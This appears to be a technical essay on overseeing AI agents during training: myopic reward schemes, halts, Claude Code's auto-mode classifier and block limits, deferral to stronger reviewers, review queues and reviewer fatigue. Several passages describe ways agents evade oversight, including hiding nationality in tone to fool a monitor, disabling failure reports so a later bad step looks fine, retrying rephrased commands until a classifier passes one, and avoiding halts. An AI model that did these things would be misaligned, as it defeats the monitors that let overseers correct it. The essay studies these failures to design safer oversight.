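The agent stays neutral about halts only if a halt doesn't affect the score of the current action or an earlier one. If a developer penalizes the agent for every halt, the agent again has an incentive to avoid halts within a single step. The agent also learns to avoid halts if the overseer lowers an action's foresight reward because a halt would keep the action from doing much for the task. To prevent this, the overseer should make its forecast as if the episode would continue.

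Farquhar and colleagues also describe a variant that counts the rewards of the next M steps and adds the foresight reward at the end of that horizon. With M = 10 and a penalty of 0.01 per step, a halt spares the agent at most 0.1 in penalties, compared with 2 in the earlier example. But the halt may also remove the foresight reward, which could be much larger. A developer who uses this variant must again estimate what the agent would have received without the halt.

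The theorem doesn't protect the current score from manipulation, so the agent can still gain by making a deletion look routine. It also covers only the incentives that come from training. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with a "character" of its own may pursue hacks that training didn't reward, and that a myopic agent can take the first step of a long hack if that step happens to score well. Before MONA training began, a language model might also have picked up a tendency to avoid shutdown.

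Halting also makes training data scarce where the agent does something new. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the maintenance agent runs 1,000 episodes of 20 steps. In 50 of them it proposes the unfamiliar repair command with ten steps to go, and the overseer halts each time. Training loses only 500 of 20,000 actions, or 2.5%, but these include all the data on what to do after that command. If a reviewer later approves the command, the agent will not have practiced the steps that follow, and the overseer will not have practiced scoring them.

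The theory of interruptible agents deals with a similar problem. The formal model in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) has the agent follow interruptions with a probability that rises towards 1 over time, which leaves it some uninterrupted experience to learn from. The company can't let real deletions through at random, but it could let some episodes continue in a copy of the system. It could also save the state at each halt and start new episodes from there once a reviewer has approved the action.

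### Repeated blocks in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode is a deployed system that combines refusals and pauses. It has been the default for new sessions on several paid plans since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its classifier mainly blocks actions it classifies as dangerous, which is not the same as abstaining. The rules in the table below come from Anthropic's current documentation and apply to the agent in use, not in training.

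| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The classifier blocks one action | Claude Code refuses the action and gives the agent a reason; the agent can try another way |
| 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, with a user present | Auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user; approving the action resumes auto mode |
| The same number of blocks, with no way to ask anyone | Claude Code refuses the action and the agent keeps working |
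| The classifier's answer is unreadable | Claude Code refuses the action |
| Ten responses in a row without a verdict, when Anthropic's server does the checking | Claude Code can stop the agent's turn |

Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the total persists until it triggers a pause. Users can't change either limit.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why one block doesn't end the session. In tests on real use, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If such errors were independent, a session with 200 harmless actions would have a 55% chance of at least one. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block. Ending the session at every block would discard a lot of legitimate work, whereas after a refusal the agent usually needs one more attempt.

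Three wrong blocks in a row would be extremely rare if the errors were independent, so a run of blocks suggests a common cause. The agent may be pushing towards something the user wouldn't want, or the classifier may lack context about the user's systems, which Anthropic's documentation says is usually the case. A person can tell which is happening, which is a good reason to pause and ask.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier rule that ended an unattended Claude Code run at the same limits, but according to the current documentation, the run now continues. Users can choose similar behavior for ordinary sessions with a setting, listed in Anthropic's changelog, that refuses any action that would otherwise wait for approval and lets the agent continue.

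The current rule keeps long unattended jobs going but also allows unlimited retries. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the classifier let 17% through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time in three attempts and 98% in twenty. Real attempts are not independent, because the classifier may recognize every version of the same action. But an agent that keeps rephrasing a command has more chances to find a version that passes.

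The maintenance company could let the agent continue overnight after a refused restart, since the agent's other work rarely depends on the restart and a mistake is easy to undo. After several refused deletions, it would be safer to end the episode once the agent has restored any service it took offline.

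## Choosing a stronger reviewer and limiting what it sees

After abstaining on an action, an overseer still has to decide whether to escalate it, and to whom. A reviewer is worth calling only if it is likely to judge this particular action better than the overseer, and by enough to justify the resources it uses. The reviewer also has to judge the action without knowing its outcome, because a score based on the outcome can bring back the reward hacking that MONA is meant to prevent.

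### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every abstention, regardless of who reviews the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, object that reviewers are better at some cases than at others. They imagine a model that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognizing melanomas without pigment. With a fixed penalty, it would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model's uncertain answer is better. Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the model to take the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses into account. They prove that this is equivalent to using a fixed penalty when the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case.

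Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best possible rule when every error costs the same and asking is free: defer whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. They also allow for a price for asking. Let a(o) be the probability that the overseer would score this action correctly, a(r) the same probability for the reviewer, L the cost of a wrong score and c the price of a review. Scoring the action costs (1 − a(o)) × L on average, and escalating it costs (1 − a(r)) × L + c. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

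(a(r) − a(o)) × L > c.

If the reviewer is always right, this becomes Chow's rule.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the maintenance company's overseer would score 70% of unfamiliar repair commands correctly, the stronger model 85% and an engineer 95%. The table shows the average cost per command, including the review, which still costs $0.05 for the stronger model and $20 for an engineer.

| Cost of a wrong score | Overseer | Stronger model | Engineer |
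|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $3.00 | $1.55 | $20.50 |
| $100 | $30.00 | $15.05 | $25.00 |
| $300 | $90.00 | $45.05 | $35.00 |

If an error costs $10, the stronger model's extra 15 percentage points are worth $1.50, thirty times its price. The engineer adds another 10 points, worth only $1. Once the company has called the stronger model, also calling an engineer is worth the $20 only if an error costs more than $200. A company that compared the engineer directly with the overseer would set this threshold at $80 and waste a lot of its engineers' time.

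These are averages, and the stronger model's own confidence can divide the cases further. Suppose it is confident about 80 of 100 repair commands and judges 90% of them correctly, but judges only 65% of the other 20 correctly. If an engineer is right 95% of the time on both groups, calling one is worthwhile when an error costs more than $400 in the first group or more than $67 in the second. This difference is the argument for a chain of reviewers, in which each passes on only the cases it is unsure about. But commands the stronger model is unsure about may also be hard for people. If the engineer judges only 80% of the second group correctly, the threshold for that group rises from $67 to $133.

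### Learning where the reviewer is better

The rule requires an estimate of the reviewer's accuracy on each kind of case. Madras and colleagues tested whether a model could learn this, using records of criminal defendants and of patients. Real reviewers' decisions were hard to obtain, so they trained a second model to act as the reviewer and gave it extra information. In one experiment they flipped 30% of the reviewer's predictions for younger defendants or male patients, which made it less accurate overall than the first model. The model trained to defer sent the reviewer fewer cases from the group with flipped predictions and more from the other group. The best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the reviewer alone. A reviewer who is worse on average, such as an engineer who knows storage systems well but little else, can therefore still be worth consulting.

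Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the deferral rule together by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. For each past case, the developer needs the input, the right answer and the reviewer's answer. The training loss is

−log p(right answer) − [reviewer was right] × log p(defer),

where the bracket is 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 otherwise. A case that the reviewer got wrong therefore pushes the model only towards the right answer, while a case that the reviewer got right also pushes it towards deferring. Suppose the overseer is 70% sure that an action is better than the group average, and the reviewer is right 85% of the time on such actions. After ideal training the model puts 0.70/1.85, or 38%, on "better than average", 16% on "worse than average" and 46% on "defer", so it defers.

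A simpler method estimates the model's confidence and the reviewer's accuracy separately and compares the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the model is limited. In their example, a model that can only draw a straight line has to classify two groups of cases, and the reviewer handles the larger group perfectly. Trained alone, the model tries to fit both groups with one line and separates neither. Trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the reviewer and fit the smaller one. Joint training should help less when the overseer is built on a large language model, which is less limited. Specializing also makes the overseer worse at the cases it will have to handle if the reviewer is unavailable.

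The proof for this loss assumes that the model can represent any rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* notes that losses of this family have no such guarantee when the model can represent only some rules, so training can fail to find a perfect combination of model and reviewer even when one is available.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) also describes how later work extended the method to several reviewers. For example, in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejon and Nalisnick (2023) derive two such losses and study whether the resulting estimates of each reviewer's accuracy are calibrated.

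A company whose staff changes may prefer a method that needs no retraining. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), the model produces a set of plausible answers for each case. If the set contains one answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise it picks a human expert, using records of which answers each expert tends to confuse. The maintenance company could add a sixth engineer once it had enough of that engineer's past verdicts.

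### When the deferral rule is itself uncertain

A deferral rule can be wrong about who would judge a case better, especially if there are few past cases of that kind. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) addresses this by letting the rule output "score", "defer" or both, where "both" means that it is unclear who should decide. Conformal prediction uses past cases to set a cutoff so that the output includes the right choice at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Fang and Nalisnick report safer decisions on tasks from image classification to hate speech detection. In an earlier version of the paper, they tested the method on small photographs, using it for abstention and consensus.

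For the maintenance company, consensus could mean having both the overseer and the stronger model score the action when the rule is inconclusive, and using the score only if they agree. This is cheap at $0.05 a case, but agreement is weak evidence if the two models were trained on similar text, so for a deletion the company should call an engineer instead. Like the calibrated thresholds, the 90% rate may no longer hold once training changes the agent.

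### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger model

Xu and colleagues tested escalation on fixed comparisons and during a training run. Their default scorer was a preference model built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on 6,766 pairs of answers. They sent a pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, when the scorer's measure of unfamiliarity, u, exceeded a threshold. As a control, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over its four categories, and the time needed to judge all 2,985 pairs.

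| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, uncertain pairs | Time, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
| 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 156 s | 149 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s | 361 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |

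Sending DeepSeek-R1 only the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs achieved 38% of the improvement from having it judge every pair. Uncertain pairs took longer to judge than random ones, presumably because they were harder, but routing by uncertainty still saved time. It reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

On RM-Bench, a harder test, the preference model alone was right 68.0% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 88.1%. Sending the most uncertain 10.7% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 71.6%, which closed 18% of the gap between the two models. Sending random pairs raised it to 70.0%. A small number of escalations cannot make up for a preference model that is weak on most of the material.

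On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, DeepSeek-R1 was slightly less accurate than the preference model, at 95.5% against 95.8%. Combining the two raised accuracy on these questions to 98.3% when 42.5% of all pairs were escalated. As in the experiments by Madras and colleagues, the two judges made different mistakes, and the combination avoided some of each judge's errors.

The effect on training was less clear. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 19,500 prompts with four answers each, and calculated each answer's advantage from its comparisons with the other three. When DeepSeek-R1 judged a pair, its verdict counted as a difference of +2, 0 or −2. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. The win rate was 24.5% before training, 28.1% after training without escalation and 29.8% when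 the 18.3% most uncertain comparisons went to DeepSeek-R1. Sending a similar number at random gave 28.5%. The confidence intervals overlap, extending about two points either way. On AlpacaEval, a similar test, the win rates after correcting for answer length were 25.4% without escalation, 26.5% with uncertainty-based routing and 26.0% with random routing. Uncertainty-based routing beat random routing at every threshold on both tests, which suggests a real but small benefit. Xu and colleagues did not report a run in which DeepSeek-R1 judged every comparison, so the largest possible gain is unknown.

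The delay was manageable because the reviewer was a model. Each training batch produced 1,536 comparisons, of which roughly 90 to 280 went to DeepSeek-R1, and the service accepted 200 requests a minute. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during training to stay within that limit. This keeps training moving, but the overseer then scores more doubtful cases itself when the service is busy.

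### Why only epistemic uncertainty is worth escalating

Xu and colleagues escalate only unfamiliar cases, and the deferral formula explains why. If people are evenly split between two proposals, no reviewer can correctly predict one person's preference more than half the time, so the difference a(r) − a(o) is zero and even a $0.05 review costs more than it is worth. But if the overseer doesn't know a repair command that every specialist knows, the difference may be 30 or 40 points.

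The experiment supports this reasoning only indirectly, because Xu and colleagues compared their method with random routing and not with escalating the pairs that the model scored as close. Their measure u also reflects only how unfamiliar an input is to the weaker scorer. A command that is unfamiliar to the overseer may be just as unfamiliar to the stronger model, so a high u could trigger a useless review. Xu and colleagues suggest also measuring the judge's uncertainty and using it to build a hierarchy of judges, possibly with human annotators for the most uncertain cases.

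### Why the reviewer must not see the outcome

Unlike most reviewers, one who sets a foresight reward can do worse with more information, because the reward must not depend on what the action led to. Suppose the maintenance agent turns off the reports of failed restarts in step 3 of an upgrade, then restarts a service carelessly in step 8. The restart fails, but the dashboard stays green. A reviewer who checks the dashboard the next day before scoring step 3 sees what looks like a smooth upgrade and gives the step a high score. Training then reinforces step 3 because it hid the failure in step 8, as ordinary reinforcement learning would. A reviewer who saw only the situation at step 3 would ask why the agent wanted to turn off the reports.

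Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulated loan applications. A language model was supposed to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite. In the data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time, so a model that hid nationality in the rewrite could get more reward.

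With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to do this through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's debts as very low relative to income, but warned that an English applicant with identical finances had very little money left over. The monitor found almost nothing to penalize. To check that nationality was the cause, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, and the agent's performance fell sharply. An agent trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and the same change had no effect on it.

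They then kept the myopic training but replaced the foresight reward, which had been a model's rating of the rewritten application. They gave the application to a frozen copy of the decision-maker, which no longer learned, and used the reward for its decision as the score. The agent again learned to hint at nationality through tone, and the frozen copy's decisions followed the hints. Freezing the copy kept the agent from coordinating with its future self, but the agent could still learn what would influence the copy.

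Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways of producing a foresight reward from safest to least safe:

| Source of the foresight reward | Main consequence |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | The agent can use plans that the overseer understands but could not carry out |
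| A stronger predictor makes the forecast | The predictor's aims may differ from the overseer's |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation or for real | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulation |
| The agent finishes the task for real | The result is ordinary reinforcement learning |

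Farquhar and colleagues support this ranking mostly with argument and leave testing it to future work. Escalation, the third method, is safer than using outcomes, but a stronger reviewer can still cause trouble if the overseer asks the wrong question. They suggest that in the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hints about nationality and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the hints are a form of cheating. The company should therefore ask its reviewers whether an action is a good idea and why, not how well the agent will score.

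Showing reviewers the outcome can expose a single bad action that looked good in advance. Liang and colleagues (2025) propose showing overseers simulated consequences, so that an answer that merely flatters the user no longer earns a high score. Farquhar and colleagues reply that this also rewards longer schemes, which are harder to detect, and that developers should fight single-step hacking by other means. The choice depends on whether single-step hacking or longer schemes are more dangerous. Hindsight may be worth the risk for an agent that answers isolated questions, but an agent that can alter the company's monitoring can also change the outcomes reviewers see.

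### Freezing the record

MONA allows slow reviews, but a slow review makes the outcome easy to find. Suppose the agent has already run a repair command and an engineer reviews it two days later. The engineer can check whether the system still works in a minute, but would need fifteen to work out what the command should have done. An engineer with a long queue will be especially tempted to check the outcome instead. Waiting for the outcome also looks responsible, because it seems like better evidence than a forecast.

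The company can prevent this by saving a record when the agent proposes the action and having the reviewer work from that record. It should contain:

- the exact command, with every variable replaced by its value;
- the files, settings and logs that the command could affect, as they were at that moment;
- the task and the agent's earlier steps;
- the other proposals in the group, if the score is relative to them;
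- the overseer's reason for abstaining.

It should leave out later logs, alerts and complaints, the agent's later steps, and whether the task succeeded.

An engineer may still need facts that the record lacks. Before the agent shuts down the old database, the engineer can call another department to ask whether it uses the database. If the engineer calls after the shutdown, they might learn that nobody has complained, which is an outcome. A workable rule is to allow facts that were already true when the agent proposed the action and that the action could not have changed. If the system can wait, the safest way to follow this rule is to pause the agent until the review is finished.

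The choice of cases can also reveal outcomes. If the company reviews a command only after something has broken, the reviewer can guess the result just from receiving the case. The company should therefore decide which cases to escalate, and in what order, before it knows how they ended. It can give an AI reviewer only the record. With only five engineers, it also has to keep a case away from the person who repaired the damage.

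The company also needs to limit what its reviewers see when it measures their accuracy. In their criminal justice data, Madras and colleagues told the simulated reviewer whether the defendant had violently reoffended, which was part of what it had to predict. Its error rate was 24%, compared with 29% for the model. This was a convenient way to simulate inside knowledge, but a company that tested its engineers on cases whose outcomes they already knew would overestimate a(r) and escalate too often.

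### Letting the agent explain its action

A frozen record can include the agent's explanation if the agent writes it before the action runs. Farquhar and colleagues allow explanations but warn that these can make single-step reward hacking more likely. The agent's reward depends on the reviewer's opinion, so training favors explanations that persuade, whether or not they are true.

How much the agent's explanation helps depends on whether the reviewer can check it. If the agent writes that nobody has connected to the old database for fourteen months, an engineer can confirm this in the saved logs, so the explanation has supplied the missing evidence. If the agent writes that a folder contains only old logs, the reviewer should check the claim against the saved list of files. If the agent writes that a repair command is standard practice, that tells a specialist nothing new and may mislead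 a reviewer who isn't a specialist.

The company could have reviewers give a provisional score before they read the agent's explanation and a final score afterwards, and record which fact changed their mind. It can then compare the accuracy of the two scores on cases with trusted answers. If explanations mostly raise the scores of bad actions, the company should stop showing them to reviewers. It should repeat the comparison as training continues, because the agent may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

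### When no reviewer can judge the action

Learning to defer always gives the decision to somebody, even if every available judge is poor, so a safe policy also needs the option of refusing the action. Suppose the agent wants to delete a folder that may hold the only backups. A wrong approval would cost $10,000, while refusing would mean buying more storage for $50. With the accuracies from the earlier example, the expected cost is $3,000 if the overseer decides, about $1,500 with the stronger model and $520 with an engineer. The engineer is the best judge, but refusing is still much cheaper. Refusing would be a poor choice if the agent had instead proposed the only repair that could restore a failed service.

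The agent can also split the action into smaller steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to shrink steps only until they can evaluate each one accurately. Instead of running an unfamiliar repair script, the agent could first run the part that only reads the disk's condition, then propose each change separately. This helps if each part makes sense by itself, but less if the danger lies in the combination. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that several steps with feedback in between are harder to evaluate as a whole than one step of the same total length. Splitting also requires more reviews, so five steps that each need an engineer cost $100 to review instead of $20.

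Making the action reversible lowers the cost of an error, though it doesn't improve the judgment. The agent could move the folder to cheap storage for a year instead of deleting it. If a mistake then costs $100, the stronger model can decide at an expected cost of about $15, which is less than the $50 for refusing. Farquhar and colleagues mention a similar precaution, preventing an agent from fully deleting files, but note that such limits work best when people know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to get around the limits. An agent that cannot delete a folder may still be able to overwrite its contents. Moving a folder can also cause immediate damage if a program needs it in its original location.

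Trying the action in a copy of the system is less safe than it seems, because it produces an outcome. If the reviewer uses that outcome to score the original proposal, the agent can learn to propose actions that merely do well in the copy. The company should treat the trial as a separate action, score it in advance on whether it is likely to be safe and informative, and leave that score unchanged whatever the result. If the agent later proposes to take the action on the real system, the reviewer can consider the trial's result, because by then it is part of the situation the agent is acting in.

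## The cost and delay of human review

A company can run many copies of a stronger model at once, but it may have only five engineers to review cases. Each case sent to an engineer takes up that engineer's time and can delay later cases. While a case waits, the agent either sits idle or trains without the verdict. A long series of similar cases can also make reviewers careless, which reduces the benefit of asking them.

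### The daily bill and the queue

The invented maintenance company pays $40 a day for the stronger model to review 800 escalated actions. Of these, 160 go on to the engineers, whose reviews cost $20 each, or $3,200 a day. The total is about $65,000 for 20 working days. Engineers review only 1.6% of the agent's actions, but their reviews account for almost 99% of the cost.

At 15 minutes a case, five engineers can handle 20 cases an hour, just enough for 160 cases in an eight-hour day. But cases arrive unevenly, so an engineer sometimes has nothing to do at ten o'clock and can't recover that time when six cases arrive at eleven.

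Queueing theory has a standard formula for the average wait, W. It assumes that cases arrive at random, that review times vary at random (with an exponential distribution), and that the first free engineer takes the oldest case:

W = P / (nμ − λ).

Here n is the number of engineers, μ the number of cases each can handle per hour, and λ the number that arrive per hour. P is the probability that a new case finds every engineer busy. With a = λ/μ,

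P = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)! + B), where B = (aⁿ/n!) × n/(n − a).

At 16 cases an hour, a is 4, B is 42.7 and the other terms in the denominator add up to 34.3. P is therefore 42.7/77.0, or 0.55, and the average wait is 0.55/4 hours, or about 8 minutes.

| Cases per hour | Share of engineers' time in use | Average wait | Average number of cases waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 2 minutes | 0.4 |
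| 16 | 80% | 8 minutes | 2.2 |
| 18 | 90% | 23 minutes | 6.9 |
| 19 | 95% | 53 minutes | 16.7 |
| 20 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

At 20 cases an hour, the backlog grows slowly at first. Roughly a dozen cases would be waiting at the end of the first day and about 60 after a month, or three hours' work for the whole team. A sixth engineer would cost another $640 a day and bring the average wait down to 9 minutes. The company could get a similar result by improving the stronger model so that it settled 84% of its cases instead of 80%. Only 128 cases would then reach the engineers, the average wait would be 8 minutes, and the company would save $640 a day.

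The formula probably underestimates the wait during a training run, because an agent starting on an unfamiliar storage system will produce many actions in a row that the overseer can't judge. It also assumes that the engineers are at work whenever cases arrive. If the agent trains around the clock and its 160 cases arrive evenly over 24 hours, about 107 of them are waiting when the engineers start in the morning. The engineers catch up only at the end of the day, and the average wait is eight hours even without randomness.

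### A threshold that depends on the backlog

A fixed threshold applies the same penalty to every abstention, but the delay from one more case depends on how busy the engineers are. If arrivals rise from 15 to 16 an hour, the extra case adds about 50 minutes to the total wait across all cases. If they rise from 18 to 19, it adds nearly ten hours.

Suppose an hour of waiting costs the company $5 and a wrong score costs $300 (both figures are invented). Suppose also that engineers are always right. At 15 cases an hour, one more review costs $20 for the engineer and about $4 for the delay, so the review is worthwhile if the overseer's score has more than an 8% chance of being wrong. At 18 cases an hour, the delay costs about $49 and the threshold rises to 23%.

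Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, base the threshold on the number of cases waiting at that moment. In their model, a language model answers a stream of questions, and a system decides whether to use each answer or send the question to human experts. It should defer when

L × (probability that the answer is wrong) > c + delay(b),

where L is the cost of a wrong answer, c the price of a review, and delay(b) the extra future cost of adding a case when b others are already in the queue. The algorithm calculates this delay backwards. It starts after the last question, when the only remaining cost is clearing the queue, then works back one question at a time, choosing the cheaper option in each situation.

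In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. The experts finish a question in 35% of rounds, so a new question with b others ahead of it takes (b + 1)/0.35 rounds on average, and the first of those rounds carries no penalty. Counting only this wait gives a minimum penalty for deferring.

| Questions already in the queue | Minimum cost of deferring | Defer only if the chance of a right answer is below |
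|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 6 | 0.82 | 18% |

The actual thresholds can be even lower, because deferring a question also delays later ones. With six questions in the queue, the system uses an answer that is four times as likely to be wrong as right, because the experts could spend their time on worse answers.

An overseer should not copy this last step because, unlike the model, it can leave an action unscored. This loses some training signal but doesn't reinforce a mistake. When the queue is long, the overseer should therefore escalate fewer actions without scoring more of them. It can also refuse an action it hasn't yet allowed.

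### Learning from late and missing verdicts

The rule requires the probability that an answer is wrong, which a confidence signal doesn't directly provide. Saketos and colleagues estimate this probability for each confidence level from the experts' verdicts. But the system gets a verdict only after a deferred question has been through the queue, and it gets no feedback on the answers it uses.

A system that gets human verdicts only on the answers it defers can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose its first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right. If it goes by the average so far, it will consider that level reliable and stop deferring those answers, so it will get no further verdicts that could correct the estimate. An unlucky start does less harm, because the system keeps deferring answers and can correct its estimate from the verdicts.

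The algorithm therefore assumes that accuracy is low until the verdicts show otherwise. It starts every confidence level at zero. After N verdicts with an observed accuracy p, it uses the lowest accuracy q for which

N × [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))] ≤ log T + log log T,

where T is the total number of rounds. The expression in brackets measures how poorly a true accuracy of q would fit the observed accuracy. For 100,000 rounds, the right-hand side is about 14. If 18 of the first 20 answers were right, the algorithm assumes an accuracy of only 34%. With 180 right out of 200 it assumes 75%, and with 1,800 out of 2,000 it assumes 86%. Given the 69% limit for an empty queue, it would still be deferring this level after 20 verdicts but could stop after 200.

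Saketos and colleagues tested the algorithm on school mathematics, competition mathematics and medical exam questions. A Qwen3-4B model answered each question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. The experts were simulated and always gave the correct answer from the dataset. The table shows how much more loss each policy incurred over 100,000 questions than the best policy with known accuracies. One wrong answer counts as one unit of loss.

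| Policy | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic estimate | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| Pessimistic estimate, smaller safety margin | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Average accuracy so far | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Confidence taken at face value | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Smaller safety margin, queue ignored | 71 | 4,985 | 5,248 |

Pessimism mattered most on the medical questions, where even unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time. On competition mathematics, agreement was more informative, and taking it at face value beat the standard pessimistic algorithm. The policy that used the running average was also erratic. In 100 runs with a smaller model on competition mathematics, its extra cost ranged from 11 to 10,658 and was generally higher in runs with fewer deferrals.

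Ignoring the queue made little difference on school mathematics, because the model was right 95% of the time and rarely needed an expert. Elsewhere it made results much worse. When Saketos and colleagues slowed the experts to one finished case every five rounds on the medical questions, the queue was full in 41% to 56% of rounds under the policies that ignored it. Those policies filled the queue with questions that weren't worth the wait, and then couldn't defer any others, however doubtful the answer.

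The algorithm assumes that accuracy at each confidence level stays constant, which is unlikely while an agent is training. If the maintenance company distinguishes ten kinds of action and wants 200 verdicts on each, its engineers need twelve and a half days to provide them, and by then the agent may behave differently. Once the algorithm starts accepting judgments at a confidence level without review, it also gets no more verdicts that could reveal a decline in accuracy at that level. The version with the smaller safety margin does slightly better because its margin widens as unreviewed cases accumulate, which eventually triggers human review again.

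### When the overseer becomes less reliable

In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) study what to do when an automated system's reliability changes and human reviewers have limited capacity. Each task has a risk score, and the system moves at random between a stable state and states in which the same score means a higher expected loss. They call this reliability drift. As in the model by Saketos and colleagues, a task should go to a person when its expected loss exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the added congestion.

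Wang and Rachev prove that when the review queue is longer, a task must be riskier to be worth escalating. The effect of drift is less clear. Each unreviewed task becomes more dangerous, which favors escalating more, but the company can also expect many more risky tasks soon, which favors saving the reviewers' time. To prove that the system should escalate more during drift, they assume that the first effect is at least as large as the second.

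Their third result shows when adjusting the threshold no longer helps. A company's safety standard requires a person to review certain tasks. If the average arrival rate of those tasks, taken over stable and drifting periods, exceeds what the reviewers can handle, every policy either breaks the standard or lets the queue grow without limit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the maintenance company's engineers are normally sent 15 cases an hour, and 35 an hour while the agent is working on unfamiliar systems. If the unfamiliar work takes up 20% of the time, the average is 19 an hour, just within the five engineers' capacity of 20, although the backlog grows by 15 cases an hour during those periods. At 30%, the average is 21, which exceeds their capacity. Wang and Rachev's remedies are to hire more reviewers or turn tasks away. A company that is training an agent can turn tasks away fairly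 easily by running fewer episodes on unfamiliar systems, but a bank can't ask its customers to make fewer payments.

In a simulation of content moderation, Wang and Rachev compared three policies. Tasks arrived at 10 a minute, and five reviewers could each handle 1.2 a minute. (The paper gives their total capacity as 7.5, but it should be 6.) The average cost was 58.37 with a fixed threshold, 27.00 with a threshold that responded only to the queue, and 26.05 with one that responded to both the queue and drift. The fixed threshold looks badly chosen because it hardly used the reviewers, leaving an average of only 0.22 tasks with them. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence about fixed thresholds in general. Compared with responding only to the queue, also responding to drift reduced the average cost by less than 4%, but it cut the rate of severe errors from 4.65% to 2.54%.

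In this model, the system always detects when drift has begun. But the maintenance company would first have to notice it, and the reviewers who could spot it by checking scores already have a growing queue. Drift in a training run may also result from the overseer's mistakes, if the agent learns to produce whatever the overseer overrates.

### Human attention

Both models assume that reviewers never make mistakes. Anthropic published evidence to the contrary in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It had hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

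The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate didn't change with session length. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so adding a reviewer like these testers after the classifier would have stopped very few more.

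Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify changing it. The testers also had less reason to be careful than most engineers, since they worked in a test environment and not on their own code. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an overseer escalates actions that are hard to judge. The study therefore measures how well people watch for a rare danger among routine prompts. An engineer who spends fifteen minutes on a single repair command should do much better. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

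Data from ordinary use also suggest that the kind of question matters. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless, and people may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, an engineer will probably think harder about one repair plan than about forty separate commands, which is a reason not to split an action into more steps than the reviewer needs.

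Reviewer fatigue can change whom the overseer should ask. If an error costs $300, the overseer is right 70% of the time and an engineer is right 95% of the time, the engineer's review is worth $75 and costs $20. If the engineer's accuracy falls to 75% by late afternoon, the review is worth only $15. The stronger model, which is right 85% of the time, would then be cheaper and more accurate than the engineer.

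Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who becomes less reliable as escalations accumulate. The reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points per review until it reaches 20%. With C = 25, it reaches 20% by the 65th review.

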